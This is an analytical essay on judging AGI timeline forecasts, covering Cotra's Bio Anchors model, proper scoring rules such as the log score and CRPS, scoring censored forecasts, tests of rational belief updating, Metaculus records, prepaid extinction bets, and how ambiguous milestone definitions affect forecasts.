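Cotra's distribution covered most of a century but gave only about 8% to arrival by 2030, the date the corrected inputs imply. It was wide mainly because she was so unsure how much computation AGI would need. But at the growth rate she assumed, a tenfold error in that requirement moves the date by less than two years. The error in the growth rate moved it by about ten years, as much as an error in the requirement by a factor of more than 100,000. She had given the growth rate a single value, as Hobbhahn complained. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also noticed that such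 a complicated model could depend on one or two vague guesses.

A defender can answer that outcomes with an 8% chance do happen, and that this one hasn't happened yet. If AGI arrives in the early 2040s, that will be among the years Cotra's model rated most likely. This is a fair defence of the curve, but not of the growth rate. Cotra herself later gave a somewhat easier milestone about a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, roughly five times what the 2020 model gave for those years.

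Making this forecast sharper and easier to refute in 2020, as critics wanted, would probably have made it worse. Narrowing the distribution around its median would have taken probability away from the early dates that now look most likely.

### Whether checkable parts redeem a wrong median

Scott Alexander, who wrote the retrospective, is impressed that correcting two inputs turns a six-year-old model into a forecast that still seems reasonable. He takes this as an answer to people who dismissed the exercise, including those who said that AI forecasters choose dates too remote for anyone to check. A researcher who discussed the matter with Yudkowsky was less enthusiastic, and said this kind of model is a bad way to predict timelines but better than any other that people have tried.

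Yudkowsky gives no credit for putting a small probability on early dates. He compares people who publicly conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship. While others try to get people into the lifeboats, this passenger announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. He thinks saying "I don't know" would have been better than saying "a bunch of wrong stuff".

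Another objection in the same discussion is that the model can produce any date. Kokotajlo changed the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, one shouldn't admit that the intuition comes first. This is a better argument that the forecast is unfalsifiable than the objection about width, since a forecaster with enough adjustable inputs can reach any date.

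Crox's correction is less open to it, because he took the inputs from measurements. But someone still has to decide which tasks resemble building AGI, because the apparent speed of progress in methods varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

Accurate inputs would not be enough to show that the model is right. Moravec also predicted that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations per second by about 2010. They passed that mark years earlier, but strong AI did not follow, because he was wrong about how much computing power it would need. Cotra's estimates of that requirement are the part of Bio Anchors that nobody can check directly before AGI arrives. Alexander says it is hard to tell whether her average of such different anchors came out well by design or by luck. The checkable parts therefore justify using the model with better inputs, but they give little support to anyone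 who relied on its median in 2020.

Yudkowsky published no distribution to compare with Cotra's, but one commenter tried to infer a date from his other statements. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The commenter took these statements to imply a median between 2028 and 2030, but admitted that both were partly jokes. By the commenter's reckoning, Yudkowsky will have done better than Cotra if AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone arrives before 2037, and worse if later.

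Yudkowsky replied that his real answer to Cotra had been that neither of them knew, and that if she insisted on a direction, her dates were too late. But "too late" doesn't specify a probability for any particular year, so his forecast can't be compared with hers using a likelihood ratio.

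## Scoring a forecast of a date before and after the event

Unlike "too late", a forecast that gives a probability to every period, as those of Narrow, Wide and Even do, can be graded. Grading it requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Some rules reward forecasters for sounding more certain than they are, so a careless choice of rule can decide the argument about wide forecasts by accident.

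### Two rules that reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who thinks arrival by 2036 is 70% likely, and reports a probability of r, expects to score 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), which is 0.3 + 0.4r. This rises with r, so the best report is 100%. Forecasters who wanted a high score under this rule would not publish a wide distribution, whatever they believed.

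A proper scoring rule removes this temptation because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, a forecaster who gave the outcome 100% scores 0, and each halving of that probability lowers the score by one point. The person with the 70% belief now expects a score of 0.7 log₂ r + 0.3 log₂(1 − r) from reporting r. The slope is proportional to 0.7/r − 0.3/(1 − r), which is zero at r = 0.7, where the expected score is highest. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of −0.88, while reporting 90% gives −1.10 and reporting 50% gives −1.00. With more than two outcomes, the expected loss from misreporting is the relative entropy between the real belief and the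 report, which is zero only when they match.

The logarithmic score ignores distance. If AI arrives in 2040, a forecaster gets no credit for having put a lot of probability on 2039. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does give credit for this. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, write it as follows:

CRPS = ∫₀ᵗ F(s)² ds + ∫ₜ^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds

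Here t is the actual arrival date and F(s) is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by date s. Before arrival the outcome is 0, so the penalty at each date is F(s)². After arrival the outcome is 1, so the penalty is (1 − F(s))². Adding the penalties over time gives the CRPS in years, and lower is better. A forecaster who names a single date with certainty gets a CRPS equal to the error, so missing by ten years gives a CRPS of 10 years.

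The CRPS is proper because the penalty at each date is proper. If a forecaster believes the event has probability p of happening by a given date and reports r, the expected penalty is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r = p. The forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty at every date by reporting the curve they believe.

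A forecast that gives some probability to "never" can have an infinite total penalty. If Wide's cumulative probability levels off at 89%, the penalty continues at 0.11² a year forever. The grader therefore has to stop adding penalties at a date fixed in advance. The figures below stop at the end of 2066, where the last dated row of the forecasters' table ends.

### What width costs and what it saves

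| Arrival | Rule | Narrow | Wide | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2030 | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −0.74 | −2.32 | −5.06 |
| Mid-2030 | CRPS in years (lower is better) | 0.7 | 4.4 | 22.8 |
| Mid-2040 | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −4.32 | −2.32 | −3.32 |
| Mid-2040 | CRPS in years (lower is better) | 6.7 | 3.9 | 14.5 |

If arrival comes in 2030, Wide scores 1.58 points lower than Narrow because its probability is more spread out. For the same reason, it scores 2 points higher than Narrow if arrival comes in 2040. Across the rows of the table, Wide's logarithmic score ranges from −3.32 to −2.32, while Narrow's ranges from −5.64 to −0.74.

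Neither forecaster expects to gain by copying the other. Narrow expects to score −1.72 with its own distribution and −2.40 with Wide's. Wide expects −2.55 with its own and −3.33 with Narrow's. If Wide followed a critic's advice to "commit to something" by publishing Narrow's distribution, it would expect to lose about 0.8 points.

These scores use the periods in the table. Each forecaster spreads the probability for 2029 to 2031 evenly over the three years, so scoring by single years would lower all three results for 2030 by 1.58 points and leave the gaps between them unchanged.

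The two rules rank the forecasters differently for an arrival in 2040. Even gets the better logarithmic score, having given that decade twice as much probability as Narrow did. Narrow does much better on the CRPS, because most of Narrow's probability was within ten years or so of the arrival, while most of Even's was many decades too late. Both rules are proper, so forecasters get their best expected score under either by reporting the probabilities they believe. But after the event each forecaster could cite the rule that ranks them higher, so the parties should choose one beforehand. The logarithmic score suits someone who wants to know which forecaster to believe, because the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The CRPS suits someone who would accept a miss of a few years.

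The logarithmic score also has no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to an outcome that occurs. If "never" had its own row and the milestone turned out to be impossible, Even would score minus infinity, and no later success could make up for it.

### Scoring while nothing has happened

A critic may not want to wait until 2040 to score the forecast. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They know only that death will come after the study's end, and they call such an observation right-censored.

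Jonkers and colleagues solve this by reducing the forecast to the same level of detail as the data. Suppose the grader scores the forecast at the end of 2031. The grader keeps the forecaster's probabilities for dates up to then, combines everything later into a single outcome, "not yet", and applies an ordinary proper scoring rule. If the milestone has not arrived, the logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to "not yet".

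| No arrival by the end of | Narrow | Wide | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| 2031 | −1.74 | −0.62 | −0.07 |
| 2036 | −3.32 | −1.15 | −0.15 |

Wide starts slightly behind Narrow because it gave more probability to the first two years. By the end of 2031, Wide is more than a point ahead.

*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) gives a short proof that this rule is proper. If f is the real distribution, the real chance of surviving past the cutoff C is S(C), and hats mark the forecaster's versions, the expected score is:

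∫₀ᶜ f(t) log f̂(t) dt + S(C) log Ŝ(C)

This is the ordinary expected logarithmic score for a forecast with one extra outcome, "later than C", so an honest forecast gets the best expected score for the same reason as before. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) shows that, under some technical conditions, only an honest forecast gets that score.

The 2021 paper showed that a false distribution can beat the true one under several other scores commonly used for censored data, including an earlier version of the CRPS. Jonkers and colleagues derive a version of the CRPS that is proper. Until the event happens, this score is the first integral, taken up to the cutoff. At the end of 2031, Narrow scores 0.58 years, Wide 0.21 and Even 0.004.

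An interim score becomes part of the final score. If the milestone arrives in 2040, Narrow's final −4.32 consists of the −1.74 from the end of 2031 and another −2.59 for the probability it gave to 2037–46, conditional on the milestone not having arrived by the end of 2031. But an interim score doesn't depend on how a forecaster divided the remaining probability, so someone who put all of it on 2032 would have the same score as someone who put it all on "never".

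The proofs also assume that the time of grading gives no information about when the event will happen. A grader who fixes the grading date in 2027 meets this condition. A columnist who grades forecasts only after a famous year has passed without the event violates it, and will record many failures by forecasters who predicted early dates.

### A quiet wait is weak evidence

Five years without arrival, by the end of 2031, would favour Even over Narrow by 0.95/0.30, or 3.2 to 1, Wide over Narrow by 2.2 to 1, and Even over Wide by 1.5 to 1. A listener who initially trusted all three equally would then give Narrow 16%, Wide 34% and Even 50%. An arrival in 2030 would have been much stronger evidence, favouring Narrow over Even by 20 to 1.

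The imbalance arises because non-arrival by a given date can favour a rival forecaster by at most 1/(1 − F) to 1, where F is the probability the first forecaster gave to arrival by that date. This limit holds even if the rival was certain that nothing would happen. For Wide, it is 1.5 to 1 at the end of 2031. A single year has a much smaller effect, and if 2027 passes without arrival, that favours Even over Wide by only 1.07 to 1.

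A year without AGI is very weak evidence, and people probably read too much into it each time. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets.

### Why an honest median slips

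Narrow should revise the forecast as years pass without the event, even if there is no other news. As with a hazard rate, Narrow divides each period's probability by the total that remains. At the start of 2032, 30 percentage points remain and 20 of them are on 2032–36, so that period now gets 67%. Half of the remaining probability falls in the first three quarters of that period, so the median is in the autumn of 2035.

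| Median as of January | Narrow | Wide | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | End of 2030 | Late 2035 | End of 2076 |
| 2029 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2038 | End of 2077 |
| 2031 | Spring 2033 | Summer 2041 | End of 2078 |
| 2032 | Autumn 2035 | Spring 2043 | Mid-2079 |

Narrow said "four years away" in 2027 and says nearly the same in 2032. Every later figure follows from the first forecast, though to an outsider Narrow seems to keep postponing the date. Wide's median date moves back even faster, by seven and a half years over the same five years. A wide forecast with much of its probability in the near future will behave like this whenever that period passes without the event.

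Some revisions do contradict the earlier forecast. In 2027 Narrow gave 90% to arrival by the end of 2036. That commits Narrow to 67% for the same deadline in January 2032 if nothing has arrived and Narrow has learned nothing else. Announcing 40% solely because nothing has arrived would be inconsistent with that commitment. With other evidence, such as a treaty banning the technology, 40% could be reasonable.

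The same commitment rules out predictable drift in the probability for a fixed date. Narrow gives a 70% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2031, which would raise the probability of arrival by 2036 to 100%, and a 30% chance that it does not, which would lower that probability to 67%. The weighted average is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 67%, which equals the original 90%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A forecaster who expects, on average, to be less confident next year about arrival by a fixed date should already be less confident today. The rule does not apply to medians, so a forecaster can consistently expect the median date to move later.

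### A test for erratic revisions

Outsiders rarely know what evidence a forecaster saw, so they cannot check each revision. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found a test that does not require this. For a belief π about a yes-or-no question, they define two quantities:

- movement = the sum of the squared changes in π
- uncertainty = π(1 − π), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%

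If someone updates correctly, the expected movement in their beliefs equals the expected reduction in their uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence comes in. Someone who keeps changing their mind should therefore, on average, be becoming more certain.

One of their examples works like an uneventful wait. A politician will win an election in three weeks unless he makes a gaffe, and each week there is a 50% chance of one. His chance of winning starts at 1/8 and rises to 1/4, 1/2 and 1 if he makes no gaffe. The movement is then 21/64, three times the initial uncertainty of 7/64. If he makes a gaffe in the first week, his chance falls from 1/8 to 0 and the movement is only 1/64. The average movement across all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 7/64.

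A single history can therefore show a lot of movement or very little even if the forecaster makes no mistakes. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, for such a forecaster starting at 50%, total movement exceeds 2.69 less than 5% of the time, and they suspect from numerical work that the true cutoff is near 1.31. A swing from 20% to 80% adds 0.36, so reaching even the lower figure takes about four such swings. There is no equivalent test for too little movement in one history, because tiny changes may be correct when little happens during the wait.

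The test is much stronger with many histories. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Prices in a large sports betting market moved about as much as they should have.

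AI forecasters mostly publish medians, which the test can't use directly. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values is suspicious by itself, because a jump that is huge on one scale is trivial on another. Medians have a similar defect, since moving the same amount of probability can shift them by very different amounts. Narrow's median shifts by about five months when ten percentage points move from 2029–31 to much later dates, while Even's shifts by ten years when ten points move from after 2066 to before 2037.

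### The published medians since 2018

The AI Futures Project has collected its members' past forecasts for AGI.

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
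| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project guessed the medians in the first two entries from the probabilities Kokotajlo had given for human-level AI by 2040, which were 30% and later 40%. The November 2020 entry refers to a "point of no return" rather than to AGI.

Waiting explains little of how the forecasts changed after that. Between January 2025 and January 2026 Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later, whereas two years without the event move Narrow's median by three months. Other evidence must have caused most of the shift. The forecasters named some of it, including an argument from benchmarks and, in Lifland's case, corrections to their model. In April 2026 the group moved its medians earlier again because the measured length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing faster than the group had assumed. In August Kokotajlo gave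 a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive before 2029. By November Lifland and colleagues all thought such an AI was likely to arrive in 2027. Their main new evidence was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself was causing most of the speed-up.

To apply the movement test, we need probabilities for one fixed event. Suppose Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2030 went from 15% in 2018 to 20%, 50%, 70%, 50% and then 85% in November 2026. All but the two 50% figures are guesses chosen to fit his medians. The movement is then about 0.30. This is more than twice the expected total, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.13, and the question is still open. Under the simplest of the bounds, a rational forecaster could still move this much up to 43%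 of the time. The test therefore falls far short of showing that he was irrational, even though his reversals in 2025 and 2026 look erratic as a list of forecast years.

The test can't show that he forecast well either, since a forecaster could pass it by reacting sensibly to a mistaken theory or by ignoring half the evidence. The series also changes meaning partway through, because the group's forecasts since August have assumed that nobody slows AI down. Other medians are conditional too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. Without that condition, the median would be around 2057.

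### Metaculus and the direction of the errors

Metaculus provides a longer public record, in which the average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about 5. By early 2025, the median forecast on its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, with the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports a median of 2033 as of February 2026. Later that year, the Metaculus median was November 2030.

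The early fall looks dramatic partly because it is measured in years. If the crowd's probability of AGI by 2035 rose from 25% to 65%, the movement was 0.16, slightly less than the initial uncertainty of 0.19. The later shifts of two or three years are small compared with an interval of more than eleven years.

The median date can move later even as a forecast becomes bolder. Metaculus has a separate question about "weakly general" AI, a less demanding milestone. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) later gave a median of February 2027, with quartiles of November 2025 and December 2029. By mid-2026 the median was September 2027, so forecasters appeared to keep pushing the date back.

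Waiting alone should have moved the median of the February 2027 forecast to early 2029. This estimate spreads the forecast's probability evenly between its quartiles, removes the part that had passed by mid-June 2026, and scales up the rest. The median moved only to September 2027, about a year and a half earlier than that estimate. New members may have joined the crowd, but on balance its members must have seen something encouraging.

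The stronger complaint about these records is that so many of the errors were in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. If forecasters could have predicted that they would keep moving their dates earlier, they should have moved them at once. But they were all watching the same technology, so their errors may come from one large surprise.

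More series would help only if they were independent. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. A resolved question contributes 0.25 on average when the starting belief is 50%, so about twelve histories would be enough. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows repeated forecasts from 15 sources, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra, Erdil and Metaculus, but the forecasts are medians, the question is unresolved, and the forecasters read each other.

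### One arrival cannot establish calibration

Even the arrival will provide only weak evidence about which forecast was better. If Narrow's probabilities are right, Narrow will outscore Wide by 0.68 points on average, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 to 1. At that rate, reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about ten independent milestones. These figures assume that everyone agrees on whether a milestone has arrived.

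One arrival is only one test of a forecast, even if the forecast covers many dates. Narrow's curve contains a probability for the end of 2028, the end of 2029 and so on, and each can be checked. But if the milestone arrives in 2050, the forecasts for the early dates all fail for the same reason.

A long record wouldn't guarantee knowledge either, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can become calibrated by randomising. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) explains this as a game against Nature. Nature can make any method that doesn't randomise miscalibrated by choosing rain whenever the stated chance is below 50% and a dry day otherwise, but it can't choose the weather to contradict a forecast that is picked partly at random.

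Doing well on a proper score is harder than being well calibrated. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every second day, and a forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is no better calibrated than one who always says 50%. But on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, the forecaster who is always right gets a perfect 0 and the one who always says 50% gets 0.25. An ignorant forecaster of AI who managed to look calibrated would still score worse than an informed one, given enough events.

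### When nobody is left to keep score

Forecasts of human extinction have a worse problem because, in the language of censoring, the event itself ends the observation. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2030 a 50% chance and another gives it 0%. If people survive, the first scores −1 and the second scores 0. If they don't, the second scores minus infinity, but nobody is left to record it. The scoring rule is still proper, but every recorded outcome is "not yet", so forecasters get the best record by saying 0%, whatever they believe.

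A bet can avoid part of this problem if the pessimist is paid first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth then. If the world ends, Yudkowsky will already have had the use of the money, and no further payment will be due.

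The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan. It is a loan, with the unusual term that the end of the world cancels the debt. Interest therefore affects what the bet says about anyone's beliefs. If money earns a real return of r a year, the pessimist gains when the probability p of the end satisfies:

100 × (1 + r)¹³ > 200 × (1 − p)

At a real interest rate of zero, the pessimist gains only if p is above 50%. At 2%, the threshold falls to 35%. At 5.5%, interest alone doubles the money, so the pessimist gains at any probability above zero. That is why Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

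The threshold shows what Yudkowsky believed only if he bet to make money. He wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, on Donald Trump's election and on a match played by the Go program AlphaGo, while Caplan had never lost a bet. Because of Caplan's record, Yudkowsky wanted him to bet on human survival.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 in 2030. Because the loan runs for less than four years, Colbourn must put the probability of the world ending before repayment above about 46% to expect a gain at 2% interest. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet, running to the end of 2027, between Colbourn and an opponent who puts the yearly risk of human extinction at one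 in ten million. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom.

Caplan adds that he thinks believers in AI doom should be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, but he has never met one who claims to be doing so. This is some evidence about how firmly people hold such views, though someone who puts the chance of doom at 20% has good reason to avoid ruinous debts that they would have an 80% chance of having to repay. The optimist also takes the risk, unrelated to AI, that the pessimist may be unable or unwilling to pay years later.

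Prepayment gives the pessimist a reason to bet, but if Yudkowsky or Colbourn won, there would still be nobody left to credit the forecast. A single bet also shows only which side of one threshold each party is on. Several prepaid bets with different end dates would reveal more of a person's distribution, provided the stakes were large enough that the parties weren't betting mainly for publicity.

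## Defining the event and its conditions so that others can check

A grader cannot score a forecast until people agree that the milestone has arrived, and people may still disagree about that when they agree on every fact about an AI system. A vaguely defined milestone also affects the forecast itself. Suppose a forecaster holds Narrow's distribution for AI that can do all the coding at a software company, and Even's distribution for AI that can do every human job. If someone asks when AGI will arrive, and the forecaster cannot tell which of the two they mean, the forecaster gives each half the weight. The combined distribution has its median at the end of 2036, and its 80% interval runs from spring 2029 to after 2066.

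Much of this uncertainty is about what a word means rather than about the future. One event has its median at the end of 2030 and the other at the end of 2076, so neither median is near 2036. Asking which event the person meant would give the forecaster about 0.6 bits of information on average, without any research. That is half as much as Wide's whole forecast contains relative to Even.

Ord's essay for Forethought compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. From the valley, hikers can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud and take photographs from above it. As they climb, a faint haze thickens until they can see only ten metres, and nobody can say at which step they entered the cloud. Later they all agree that they are above it, which stands for superintelligence. The concept of the cloud was useful for planning from a distance but not at the boundary. Ord thinks AI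 is already in the haze. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best systems of the time should count as AGI, and Ord, who sets the bar a bit higher, accepts that this is debatable.

An ambiguity of a few years in how an event is defined hardly matters to someone with a median of 2060, but it can matter a great deal to a forecast of 2028. Ajeya Cotra separates three thresholds that people mix up when they talk about AI automating AI research. At "adequacy", research would continue, with difficulty, if every human left. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the humans would. At "supremacy", it would go faster without the humans. Cotra expected about three years between the first and the last, so someone who thinks adequacy is a year away could truthfully say that AI research will be automated in one year or in four. Adequacy might also pass unnoticed,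 because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

### Milestones with a written test

In the best-known public question on the subject, Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges use text, images and audio to try to expose the machine. It must also do well on exam questions from many fields and on programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A demonstration, a statement by the developers or a committee vote can settle the question. In December 2026 about 1,900 forecasters put the date at 15 April 2030.

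A developer could build a system that passes exactly these tests but can do little else. Manifold's play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model that cannot develop new abilities for itself might qualify. A handful of traders gave a 76% chance that the question will prove too weak in this way. The market's creator will decide by whether they feel comfortable calling the system that meets Metaculus's criteria AGI, a standard that is closer to what most people care about but that nobody else can apply.

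An older question about "weakly general" AI now has the opposite fault. Metaculus (2023) requires one system to do several things a typical college-educated person finds easy. It must pass the kind of Turing test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, whose contest has since closed. It must also beat three quarters of students on the maths section of the SAT, the American university entrance test, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams, and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

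Language models reached that SAT score in 2023, yet Metaculus still listed the question as open in mid-2026. In another betting market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet "no" because of the video game and the requirement for a single unified system. Developers have little reason to teach their best model a game from 1984, and few could show that a model trained on much of the web had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. AI can therefore have the abilities this question is meant to test long before it meets all the stated conditions.

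If anyone contests the outcome on Metaculus, the question's author picks two AI experts and decides with them. The betting market instead required "industry experts" to agree, and one commenter refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased.

Forecasters also don't always answer the question as written. According to the AI Futures Project, when Kokotajlo forecast human-level AI on Metaculus in 2018, he took the question to mean something like AI that matches top experts, although the question might resolve before AI reaches that level. A crowd forecast combines the forecasts of people who studied the criteria with those of people who went by the title, so some of its spread comes from different readings of the question.

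### Milestones that depend on a company's choices

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the Automated Coder as an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. But an AI meets the AI Futures Project's test if the company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI. A company might have that preference even if the AI still needed some of the engineers. Similarly, a hospital would probably rather lose its surgeons than its electricity, although electricity can't replace surgeons.

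Since no company will run this experiment, outsiders have to infer the answer from other data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, the average answer was 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2 for the present and 20 for the Automated Coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The wait is then:

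months to arrival = 5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, delays the forecast date by only three and a half months. Assuming that today's uplift is 1.2 instead of 2 delays it by almost a year. If the trend is exponential, people can disagree a good deal about the threshold without moving the date much, and they would do better to argue about how to measure today's uplift.

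The group's top-expert milestone is harder to check, because the group doesn't list the tasks that make up "virtually all cognitive tasks" or say who would judge them. The milestone also requires more than automated research, so evidence about research can easily be mistaken for evidence about the milestone. For example, the AI Futures Project's November forecast of such AI relied largely on METR's report on the speed-up at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the report concerns only AI research. People who forecast later dates usually expect the delay to come after research is automated, for example because AI will need data from other fields that it cannot collect quickly. If they are right, the report is strong evidence about automated research but almost none about the top-expert milestone. The AI Futures Project itself calls its model's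 step from research ability to general ability very rough.

People can disagree about whether AI has crossed even a numerical threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI be a plausible cause. In November 2026, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

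METR's best estimate of the speed-up was almost exactly 2, but Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. They also estimate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.7. The measurement is therefore too rough to show whether the threshold of 2 was reached, and the answer also depends on whether that threshold applies to the whole speed-up or only to the part that AI caused. Anthropic itself judges whether the definition is met, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

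### Jobs, growth and revenue

Economic tests avoid some of this because statisticians already collect the data. Ord's rough test for transformative AI already includes one, the doubling of technological progress. Ord also suggests another, that AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable. The table compares both with the other milestones and includes a suggested judge for each test that lacks one.

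| Milestone | Who could judge, and from what | How AI could meet the letter but not the spirit |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | The question's author and two experts, from test results | Specialist programs pass as one system because they share an interface |
| General AI (Metaculus) | The developers or a committee, from a demonstration | A model trained for the listed tests fails at most other work |
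| Automated Coder | The company's managers, from uplift and staffing | Engineers cannot work without the AI, and it cannot work without them |
| Top-expert AI | A panel of experts, from work graded blind | The AI wins on every short task but cannot hold down a job |
| Half of people permanently unemployable | Statistics offices, from labour surveys | A long depression has put people out of work |
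| Technological progress doubled | Economists, from productivity figures | Productivity rises as the economy recovers from a slump |
| AI revenue above a stated sum | Auditors, from company accounts | AI companies mostly sell to one another |

The data for the economic tests come late. Nobody can confirm that a job loss is permanent until years afterwards, and Ord wants plans to produce results before then. Revenue is the quickest to check, but the AI Futures Project says it is unclear how much revenue would count as AGI. Its simple extrapolation in December 2025 assumed that revenue would grow 4.1-fold annually from about $20 billion a year, reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031. A threshold of $10 trillion would move that date about 20 months earlier.

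Some forecasters let a panel vote later on what happened instead of writing a test in advance. This works if everyone remembers that the forecast is about the vote. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched events. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. It corrected the wording after a critic objected. An expected vote share and a probability can differ widely, since someone who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives it no chance of winning a majority.

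### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The largest surveys of AI researchers show how much a forecast date can depend on the wording of the question. The research group AI Impacts ran them in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with nearly identical questions each time, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues answered.

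Some respondents forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave each milestone a 10% and a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% | Responses (tasks, occupations) |
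|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 259, 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 461, 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 1,714, 774 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. The survey may have contributed to this gap, because people who answered about occupations had first named a job they expected to be among the last automated. The gap is more than three times the 20 years between the 10% and 50% dates for tasks.

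A second difference in wording moved the dates. Some respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and named the year by which the milestone would be that likely, while others were given years and estimated the probability for each. Both groups were describing the same kind of curve, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) shows that the group given years made later forecasts. The AI Futures Project concludes from these effects that most of the experts had not thought much about the question. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat 2047 or 2116 as the field's considered view. The change between surveys is more trustworthy than either date, because the wording stayed the same and both 50% dates moved earlier after 2022, by 13 and 48 years.

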